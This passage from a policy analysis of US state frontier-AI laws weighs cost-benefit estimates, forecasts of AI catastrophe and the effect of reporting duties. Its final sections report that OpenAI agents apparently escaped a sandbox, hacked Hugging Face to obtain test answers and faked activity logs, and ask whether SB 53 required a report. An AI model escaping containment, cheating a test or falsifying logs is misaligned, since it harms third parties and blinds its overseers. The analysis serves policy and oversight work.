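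Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, so the left side is the ratio of this spending to consumption. On the right, η (eta) is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is δ (delta), and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in multiples of yearly consumption. The reasoning is that people should keep giving up consumption until the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of survival.

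Jones first tries some deliberately low numbers. Spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, the risk is 1%, and a $10 million life is about 180 times average yearly consumption of $56,000. The product is

$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%$$

so he suggests that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be justified.

In the full model, the baseline risk is 1% and arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it. Jones notes in slides from August 2025 that spending an entire year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The model's best level of spending is still 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The optimum falls to 8.3% if the baseline risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable.

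Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, such as a baseline risk from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, because the risk was too low or spending reduced it too little. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where it was zero fell to 12.8%.

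These optimal levels look much too high given the model's inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000. The cost is therefore about four times the benefit.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model treats a decade as one period, so its spending and consumption are ten-year amounts, but it values a life at 180 times one year's consumption. The multiple should be 18 times ten-year consumption. Then the first dollar of spending in the baseline case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Most of the random runs would probably give zero too. The result of the rough calculation falls from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.18% a year if the spending lasts ten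 years.

The later versions don't seem to fix this. The slides use the same inputs and report the same results, and Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school, still gives an average slightly above 8%. It also quotes Jones's recommendation that the United States spend at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year.

Spending on AI safety could still be worthwhile after the correction, because the result depends heavily on how effective the spending is, and nobody has measured that. Jones assumes that even the first dollars reduce the risk very little. At his baseline, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost about $9 trillion. That is more than twenty times Shulman and Thornley's estimate for the same reduction, though their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war. If spending were ten times as effective as he assumes, the corrected optimum would be about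 2% of GDP a year, far above current spending. His claim that society spends too little could easily be right, even though his 15.8% figure is wrong.

### From a spending target to a particular law

Suppose a legislator accepts that removing a 1% chance of extinction is worth $100,000 to each American, or $34 trillion in all. That is the value of removing the whole risk, and a law's benefit is only the value of the part it removes. The state laws cost developers perhaps $17 million a year, about a two-millionth of the $34 trillion, but their low cost doesn't show that they are worth having, because a law could cost even less and prevent nothing.

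A reader could easily make this mistake with a related model. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) found that society would pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if the probability of catastrophe is at the very bottom of the range AI experts give. This estimate compares a risky future with one in which the catastrophe is certain not to occur. It is therefore the most that complete safety could be worth, which no filing requirement provides.

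The spending studies also give little guidance on which policies to choose. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package is research funding. Jones ends his slides with open questions, including whether to slow AI down, concentrate on narrow uses such as medical research, or tax AI chips to pay for safety work. None of these is a duty to publish a framework or report incidents, so evidence that one of them works would not support such a duty.

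Regulation also has costs that a spending model may leave out. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, asks whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect that pace. In Jones's model, income grows regardless of how much society spends on safety, so the only cost is the consumption people give up now. The model omits losses from delayed AI models.

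Supporters of regulation can draw one useful argument from this work. According to Gilson, Jones describes AI companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company expects its rivals to race ahead anyway and sees little point in slowing down alone, so all of them take more risk than they would choose together. That is a good reason to think companies will underinvest in safety without outside pressure, but it doesn't show that a reporting law applies enough pressure.

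### When everyone may die together

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from risks that people face separately. If 10,000 workers each take a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, probably one or two of them die and the others carry on. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all 10,000 has the same expected number of deaths, but the community either survives intact or disappears. Multiplying expected deaths by a VSL of $10 million treats the two risks as equally bad.

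Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, doubts that society's choices support this. She looks at asteroid defence, where governments have already had to decide what protection from extinction is worth. She puts the yearly chance of an asteroid destroying all or a substantial part of the United States at 2.4 in a million and guesses that NASA's work has halved it. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation. A generously estimated cost of $3 billion implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

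Her figure is probably a little low. About 40% of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, and the calculation counts these as if they would kill every American. Leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still under a sixth of Jones's figure. The Covid comparison at the start of Jones's paper gives a similar value. The United States lost about 4% of GDP responding to a mortality risk of 0.3%, which is about $1.1 million per life if the response prevented all those deaths, and more if it prevented only some.

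But a government's budget is weak evidence of what people value. Chevalier reports a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge and so put little pressure on politicians. Deflecting an asteroid also benefits other countries, which gives every government a reason to let others pay. Either problem would keep spending low even if people privately valued their lives at $10 million.

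Other considerations suggest that $10 million per life is too low. A person's own death is no less of a loss because others die at the same time, and most people would also pay something to protect their children and friends. Shulman and Thornley point out that American and British authorities have recommended placing a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than accidental ones because cancer is a more unpleasant way to die. They think the same applies to deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered plague. They also describe a survey in which 23% of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% when they also asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

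These answers are too unstable to supply a better price. An analyst can reasonably use $10 million for the main estimate and also report the result at $1 million, which is close to what governments have spent. If a rule's benefits exceed its costs only at the higher price, the analyst should tell the legislature.

### Whether people could afford it

An average American who consumes $56,000 a year for another 40 years will consume about $2.2 million in total, so they could not pay $10 million to avoid certain death. At the same rate, avoiding a 23% risk of death would cost $2.3 million, which is still more than they will ever consume.

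The cap matters much less for small risks. Jones answers that $100,000 looks impossible only when compared with a single year's income, since it is roughly 5–10% of income when spread over 10 to 20 years. A more careful calculation should still account for how each further sacrifice hurts more as people have less left. The table does this using γ = 2, from Jones's earlier model. It shows the share of remaining lifetime consumption that someone would give up to avoid a risk, ignoring discounting.

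| Risk of death avoided | Price by simple multiplication | Price when each further sacrifice hurts more |
|---|---|---|
| **0.01%** | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| **1%** | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| **10%** | 45% | 31% |
| **50%** | 225% | 69% |

Simple multiplication is nearly right at 1% but badly wrong at 10%. For a frontier AI law, the relevant figure is how much the law reduces the risk, not the total risk. Even if an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, the first row applies to a law that lowers it by 0.01 percentage points, and the income cap hardly matters. The cap is a better objection to programmes that claim to remove most of a large risk.

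### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that cost-benefit analysis can go badly wrong when it assesses major catastrophes one at a time. A society may not want to pay for every programme that would avert a catastrophe, even if each is worth its cost when considered alone.

Suppose a country faces five unrelated catastrophes. It would permanently give up 20% of its consumption to avert any one of them, and averting each costs 15% of whatever consumption is left. Separate assessments would approve all five programmes. With γ again at 2, Martin and Pindyck's method gives a different answer:

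| Number averted | Most the country would pay | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20% | 15% |
| **2** | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| **3** | 42.9% | 38.6% |
| **4** | 50% | 47.8% |
| **5** | 55.56% | 55.63% |

The country does best by averting two and living with the danger of the other three. Averting all five would leave it slightly worse off than doing nothing. The programmes are expensive enough to make the country poorer, so each one makes the next harder to afford.

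The state AI laws cost far too little for this to matter, since $17 million is less than a millionth of US GDP, but it does matter for recommendations like Jones's. If spending 15.8% of GDP on AI safety is justified, someone could use the same method to request similar sums for preventing pandemics and nuclear war, and a legislature would have to consider the requests together.

Cheap measures can still overlap in what they prevent. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the second would reduce it by only 0.25 more. New York's act may likewise remove less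 risk now that California's law is part of its baseline.

### Whose lives count

An AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere, but a legislature answers to the people of one state or country. Economists use the term *standing* for the question of whose gains and losses to include, and how it is answered can change the result more than any other choice. The next table shows the value of lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, depending on who is counted.

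| People with standing | Population | Expected lives saved | Value at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois** | 13 million | 130 | $1.3 billion |
| **California** | 39 million | 390 | $3.9 billion |
| **United States** | 340 million | 3,400 | $34 billion |
| **World** | 8 billion | 80,000 | $800 billion |

The last figure applies the American VSL to everybody. Estimates of the VSL tend to rise with income, and Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half the American ones. Using local values would give a lower total for the world, but it would also count a poor person's death as a smaller loss than a rich person's.

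An assessment should count costs and benefits within the same boundary. If it counts only Illinois lives, it should also count only the costs that fall on people in Illinois. Much of the cost of complying with SB 315 will fall on shareholders and customers elsewhere, so Illinois residents may bear very little of it. Counting compliance costs nationwide but lives only in Illinois would bias the result against the law, and counting lives more widely than costs would bias it in favour.

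Every state also has a reason to wait for another to act, because a safer model in California protects people in Illinois as well. Chevalier makes the same argument about countries. If the United States pays for safety research, others can benefit without contributing, and if it restricts AI development, some might speed up their own and undo part of the gain. Shulman and Thornley's answer is cooperation. By their cautious estimate, a programme that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone, but it could be a bargain for a group of countries that share the cost.

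They also argue for including foreign lives in American assessments. Saving foreigners matters morally, and the Biden administration already counted harm abroad in its estimate of the cost of carbon dioxide emissions. Under the 2003 guidance now in force, a federal agency would report deaths abroad separately. A state legislature is not bound by that guidance and could use either approach. Showing both totals seems best, because a voter in Illinois may care about people in Kenya without wanting to value them exactly as an economist would.

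### Discounting and future generations

If the danger is close, the discount rate matters less than one would expect from how much people argue about it. Discounted over ten years, Shulman and Thornley's $1.27 trillion shrinks to about $946 billion at 3% and $646 billion at 7%. The 3% figure is nearly 1.5 times the 7% figure, whereas the Department of Transportation's highest value for a life is more than twice its lowest.

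Most of the benefit in these calculations goes to people already alive. Shulman and Thornley estimate that Americans alive in 2025 would get about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. Counting only those people, their cautious estimate of the benefit is still $517 billion, enough to cover the cost of the package.

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Jones counts a small part of this loss by including one future generation the size of today's population and valuing each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the value of avoiding extinction and raises his baseline optimum from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. The tripling follows directly from these assumptions, though the unit problem affects both percentages. Including a second generation would make the value five times as high, and with a hundred,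 future generations would outweigh almost everything else in the calculation.

Shulman and Thornley think this argument proves too much. If the loss of all future people is overwhelmingly bad, a government should accept extreme sacrifices now for a tiny reduction in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies. Voters would reject that, and many people don't accept that failing to create happy future people is a loss at all. A practical objection to basing a law on this argument is that it could justify nearly any rule with some chance of working, so it would barely help a legislature choose between a good rule and a poor one.

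Shulman and Thornley would rather measure what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people and add that sum to the benefits. The US Justice Department set some precedent for counting moral concern this way when it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans contributed an average of $5 each a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. They would spend this money on projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe.

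## Estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. AI hasn't yet caused a catastrophe, so the same method gives an estimate of zero, but a few years without a catastrophe rule out very little. Suppose frontier models have been in use for three years. If the chance of a catastrophe were 63% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only annual chances above 63%. That record also comes from weaker models than the ones a new law would cover.

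An assessor who needs a value for *p* therefore has to rely on other evidence. Most of it is the opinion of researchers and forecasters. The rest comes from calculations that break a disaster into steps and from incidents that could have ended worse.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known survey. It published the fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The group emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

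The median had been 5% in 2023, but this doubling overstates the change in opinion. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave 10% or more. People tend to answer in round numbers, and if a couple of dozen respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%. The mean, which was 16.2% in 2023 according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), changed much less.

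Researchers also disagree widely. A chart in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* shows that a quarter of them gave estimates of 1% or less and another quarter gave estimates of 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

Some of the answers depend on the wording. AI Impacts checks for this by randomly assigning different versions of its questions. Its *FAQ* reports that in 2023 all three versions of the extinction question had medians of 5% or 10%, which is reassuring. The answers about timing were much less consistent. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the same odds that every occupation would be automated by 2098, a gap of 56 years between events that should be close together.

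Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer. Even if everyone who didn't answer thought the risk was zero, the mean across all those invited would still be about 1.4%. Other samples are far less representative. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was about 50%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also puts the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, but the non-profit that interviewed him found its interviewees through its own contacts.

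Nobody can check these answers, a more basic problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting what society will do with it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such figures don't come from any validated model or method. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton considers 10% "not unreasonable" but told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

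### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records of predicting world events). In May and June 2026, the panel considered two kinds of disaster short of extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports expert forecasts of whether AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

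The smaller catastrophe is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the probability of such an event by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and members of the public at 35%.

The superforecasters were the more worried group, which is striking because an earlier exercise with 22 participants found the opposite. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, more than 150 times lower. The two exercises had different participants and questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that much of the dispute is about whether an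 AI disaster could grow large enough to end humanity, with far less disagreement about whether AI will kill 50 people.

Panel members who predict well on ordinary questions have no track record on AI catastrophe, and a forecast for 2100 can't be scored in time to be useful. Some panel members also expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so their low estimates partly reflect the regulation they expected. Using those estimates in a cost-benefit analysis as the chance of catastrophe *without* a law would understate the risk.

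The Forecasting Research Institute now also publishes weekly forecasts from AI models in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Four leading models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities, and the institute reports the median. In September 2026, the median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

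An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark two months earlier. That is evidence of skill at ordinary forecasting questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill declines as questions become more unusual. Models may also repeat what people have already written. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 models a question from the researcher survey. The 10% in its title matches the researchers' latest median, and the models' training data probably contained many such estimates.

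### From a century to a year

These forecasts cover decades, but an assessor comparing yearly costs and benefits needs a yearly probability. If the risk is the same every year, the conversion is

$$p = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/T}$$

where *P* is the probability over the whole period and *T* is the number of years. A 10% chance over a century becomes 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.105% a year. Simply dividing by 100 gives nearly the same answer, but the shortcut fails for large probabilities. The experts' 62% by 2050 works out at 3.9% a year, whereas division gives only 2.5%.

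The assumption of a constant risk matters much more than the arithmetic. If the whole 10% falls within the next decade, because that is when people first build dangerous systems and learn to control them, the yearly chance is 1.05% until then and zero afterwards. A ten-year law would then cover ten times as much risk as the century average implies, so its estimated benefit would be ten times as high. If half the risk falls in the first decade, the yearly chance in that decade is about 0.51%. If the danger is more than ten years away, a ten-year law prevents nothing directly, though it may leave behind useful institutions.

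The main AI Impacts question has no deadline, so even treating its 10% as a figure for this century is a guess. News reports can also change the deadline in a public statement. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade". A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, but a 10% chance by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year.

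The institute's forecasts are more useful because they cover several dates. The table shows the yearly chances they imply of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The figures are approximate because the median forecaster for one date may not be the median forecaster for another.

| Period | LEAP experts (the human panel) | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| **Next 12 months** | Not given | 0.01% |
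| **Average to the end of 2030** | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| **2031–2050** | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| **2051–2100** | 0.06% | 0.14% |
| **Average to 2100** | 0.07% | 0.18% |

The experts' figures stay nearly constant over the century, so averaging them introduces little error. But the AI models' century average is about 18 times their forecast for the next 12 months, so an assessor who used it would greatly overestimate what a law could prevent in its first year.

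### Extinction, mass deaths and the statutory threshold

People often quote the survey figure for extinction in debates about laws whose threshold is 51 casualties, a far smaller event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of outcomes between these two in scale. Over three anonymous rounds, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, revising their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning. They judged that 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

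| Event | Who answered | Probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction or permanent disempowerment** | AI researchers | 10%, no deadline | Unknown |
| **More than 10% of people die** | LEAP experts | 5% by 2100 | 0.07% |
| **Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost, for each of 18 risks** | 272 experts | Over 10% in five years | Over 2% |
| **At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage** | LEAP experts | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% |
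| **Same event** | Superforecasters | 70% by 2050 | 4.8% |

The third row doesn't fit with the others. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. The LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

The definitions explain at least part of the gap. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that the 272 experts also counted severe damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. Their list of risks included inequality, unemployment and environmental harm, which build up gradually and often overlap. The American state laws cover single incidents, so an assessor shouldn't use the experts' figures to evaluate those laws.

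The last two rows come closest to the threshold in California's SB 53, but SB 53 also counts serious injuries, and its threshold for property damage is a hundredth of the panel's. Both differences make a catastrophe under SB 53 more likely than one under the panel's definition. However, the panel members most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Many of these events could fall outside SB 53, for example because they involve ordinary AI software. Perhaps 2% to 5% a year is a fair starting range, but nobody seems to have asked forecasters about SB 53's definition.

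Using the wrong row would cause a larger error than most other mistakes in an assessment. A tenth of Americans is 34 million people, and at $10 million per life, their deaths would be a loss of $340 trillion. At a probability of 0.07% a year, the expected annual loss is about $240 billion. If the smaller event has a probability of 3.9% a year and always kills exactly 50 people, the expected annual loss is about $20 million. Multiplying the smaller event's probability by the larger event's harm would give $13 trillion a year, a figure no forecaster on the panel has endorsed.

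### Multiplying the steps

In a scenario model, analysts break a disaster into steps, estimate each one and multiply the estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people a year seriously try to make a pandemic pathogen, 1% of them succeed in the laboratory, and 10% of those who succeed cause a pandemic. The expected number of pandemics is 20 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.02 a year, which is roughly a 2% annual chance of one. If AI triples the laboratory success rate, the risk rises to about 6%, and an assessment of an AI law should count only the 4 percentage points that AI adds.

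This method makes people say which step they disagree about. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, for example, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter model tricking someone into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the laboratory step, because the sequence, temperature and environment all have to be right and one misplaced piece can ruin the attempt.

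However, multiplying the inputs also multiplies their errors. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. The steps may also be linked, since a system able to design a pathogen might be good at persuading people to make it. A model of one route also leaves out all the others, including those its designer didn't think of.

The LEAP panel's forecasts make a simple two-step model possible, with the speed of AI progress as the first step. If progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2050. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the chance is 5%. With a one-in-four chance of rapid progress, the total is

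$$0.25 \times 5\% + 0.75 \times 1\% = 2\%$$

which matches the experts' overall forecast. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 75% likely would get 4% from the same inputs. The institute describes the effect of rapid progress as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the chance rises from 0.08% to 1%, more than twelvefold, and those are the years a new law would cover first.

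### Evidence about the laboratory step

Experiments can replace some of the guesses in a scenario model. In a randomised trial published in 2026, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to novices' success at work in a biology laboratory. This result supports Xing's doubts. If AI gives no help with the laboratory step, the extra risk in the pandemic example falls from 4 percentage points to zero.

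But a trial can find "no significant difference" even when AI has a real effect, if few people succeed. Suppose four of 75 people succeed without AI and eight of 75 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, yet a gap that size could easily arise by chance. The actual trial also tested novices using models that developers have since replaced, so it gives little guidance on what a trained biologist could do with a newer model.

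However, developers reported in 2026 that some of their models had reached the high-risk thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Some LEAP forecasters also took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities already existed.

These results are compatible. A developer's threshold describes what a model can do, but a novice with a capable model may still ruin the experiment, and an attack also needs someone who wants to carry it out. Reaching a threshold should therefore raise an assessor's estimate for one step toward an attack, by an amount that depends on the tests behind the threshold. Reaching it does not by itself make an attack likely. Test results are probably a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks, where the model can do much of the work itself and there is no laboratory step.

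### Near misses and smaller losses

Safety engineers in other industries often learn from near misses, which are accidents that almost happened. If an industry has 50 near misses for every disaster and records five near misses a year, it can expect a disaster about once a decade. AI has had some possible near misses, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but no disasters, so nobody knows the ratio. Assuming one disaster per 50 near misses gives a risk estimate ten times higher than assuming one per 500. The count of near misses is also unreliable because it rises when companies report more of them, even if the danger stays the same.

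Smaller losses are easier to measure, and Harford suggests that we may learn something about larger risks from them. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI grew from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median LEAP expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many small thefts don't count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but the FBI publishes a new total every year, so a legislature can check the experts' forecasts long before 2050.

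## How much of the risk a reporting or planning rule removes

An assessor with a reliable probability of catastrophe would still need to know how much of that probability a law removes. This share, the *e* in the comparison, is the least studied term, and nobody seems to have measured it for a frontier AI law. None of the state duties stops a disaster directly. A framework or an incident report prevents harm only if somebody reads it and acts differently as a result.

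### How each duty is supposed to work

| Duty | How it could prevent harm | Where it most easily fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | The company promises real safeguards, outsiders notice weak or broken promises, and the company improves or gets sued | The promises are vague, or the safeguards don't work |
| **Model report** | Customers and researchers learn of a danger and press the developer to reduce it | It can arrive on release day, and it leaves out unreleased models |
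| **Incident report** | The developer notices an incident and reports it, and the authority warns others or tightens the rules | The incident falls outside the legal definition |
| **Whistleblower protection** | An employee sees a danger and reports it, and someone acts | The law doesn't protect that employee |
| **Outside audit** | The auditor finds a problem and the company fixes it | The auditor sees too little, or checks the company against a weak framework |

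A framework works partly through the threat of a lawsuit, since SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about it. But a company can reduce that legal risk by promising less, because the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, according to a California Assembly analysis. Late amendments also exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the changes. A company that honestly overrates its safeguards would therefore have a good defence.

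Keeping every promise in a framework doesn't make a model safe either. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose a more demanding document, the *safety case*, in which a developer must argue that a particular system is safe enough. Their example sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer would have to explain why following its framework keeps the risk below that limit. None of the state laws requires such an explanation. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, and most practitioners believe they work, but Buhl and colleagues found "little empirical evidence" that they do.

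Complying with paperwork rules can also hide a danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Operators and officials followed formal compliance procedures while overlooking serious safety problems that they found uncomfortable to discuss.

Model reports have a narrower gap. A developer must produce one when it releases a model to others, but companies often use their most capable models internally first. For internal use, SB 53 requires only a confidential summary to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally every three months. The agency's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, quotes the duty as covering "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that assesses little has little to summarise. Arnold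 and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that this kind of duty rewards companies for skipping assessments unless the law also sets a minimum.

Whistleblower protection is the only one of the five that can work when a company's managers want to hide something. SB 53 lets an employee sue over retaliation. Once the employee shows a violation, the company has to prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. But the act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents (Luskin, 2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). It does not protect an engineer on another team who discovers a problem, or contractors or outside auditors.

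How much an audit reveals depends on the auditor's access. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They still found a good deal that OpenAI hadn't announced, so even a restricted audit can be useful. Illinois's auditors will see more, but they will mainly check whether a company complies with its own framework.

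An assessor can turn one of these chains into a rough number by guessing a probability for each link. For incident reports, with invented inputs:

- A smaller incident of the same kind comes before half of all catastrophes.
- The developer notices 80% of these incidents.
- The legal definition covers 20% of the incidents it notices.
- Half of the reports make someone outside the company understand the danger.
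- In half of those cases, someone acts in time.
- The action works half the time.

The product is 1%, which is the share of the baseline risk this duty would remove. If the legislature widened the definition to cover 80% of noticed incidents, the share would rise to 4%. The links are probably not independent, because a company that is slow to notice incidents may also write poor reports. But the legal definition still deserves close attention, because it makes a large difference in this example and is one of the few links a legislature controls completely.

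### Would a report have been due for the July attack?

The attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, was the first serious test of that definition. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, inside a *sandbox* (a computing environment cut off from the internet). Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models had found a way online by May 26, and that an internal team at OpenAI noticed. Between July 9 and 13, agents built on the models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI announced its part on July 21.

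On August 10, a Cal OES official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had reached a more tentative version of the same conclusion in July. Nobody was hurt, so the only category that could apply was deception of the developer, which has three parts:

1. **The model must deceive its developer to get around controls.** Arnold and Llerena thought this uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The METR investigation later found that they had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes this part much easier to satisfy.
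2. **It must happen outside a test designed to provoke the deception.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking inside the sandbox, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better.
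3. **It must show materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest part. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. That is a long way from 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

One can reasonably argue that a report was due, but the agency that receives the reports rejected that argument. If experts still disagree weeks after an attack, a company that would rather not report can easily conclude within 15 days that it doesn't have to.

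Legislators chose the narrow definition. While the bill was before them in 2025, its sponsor's press release on the California Senate website listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents companies would have to report. Late amendments then limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Cal OES defends this by saying the act isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But ten companies are unlikely to file so many trivial reports that the agency would miss an important one. If one company filed 80 reports in a year, the agency would receive fewer than two a week from it. At ten hours per report and $200 an hour, they would cost the company $160,000.

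### What a report could have changed

If the attack and the earlier escape had both been reportable, the reporting deadline would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident, and SB 53 doesn't define "discovered."

| Date of discovery | 72-hour deadline (New York, Illinois) | 15-day deadline (California) |
|---|---|---|
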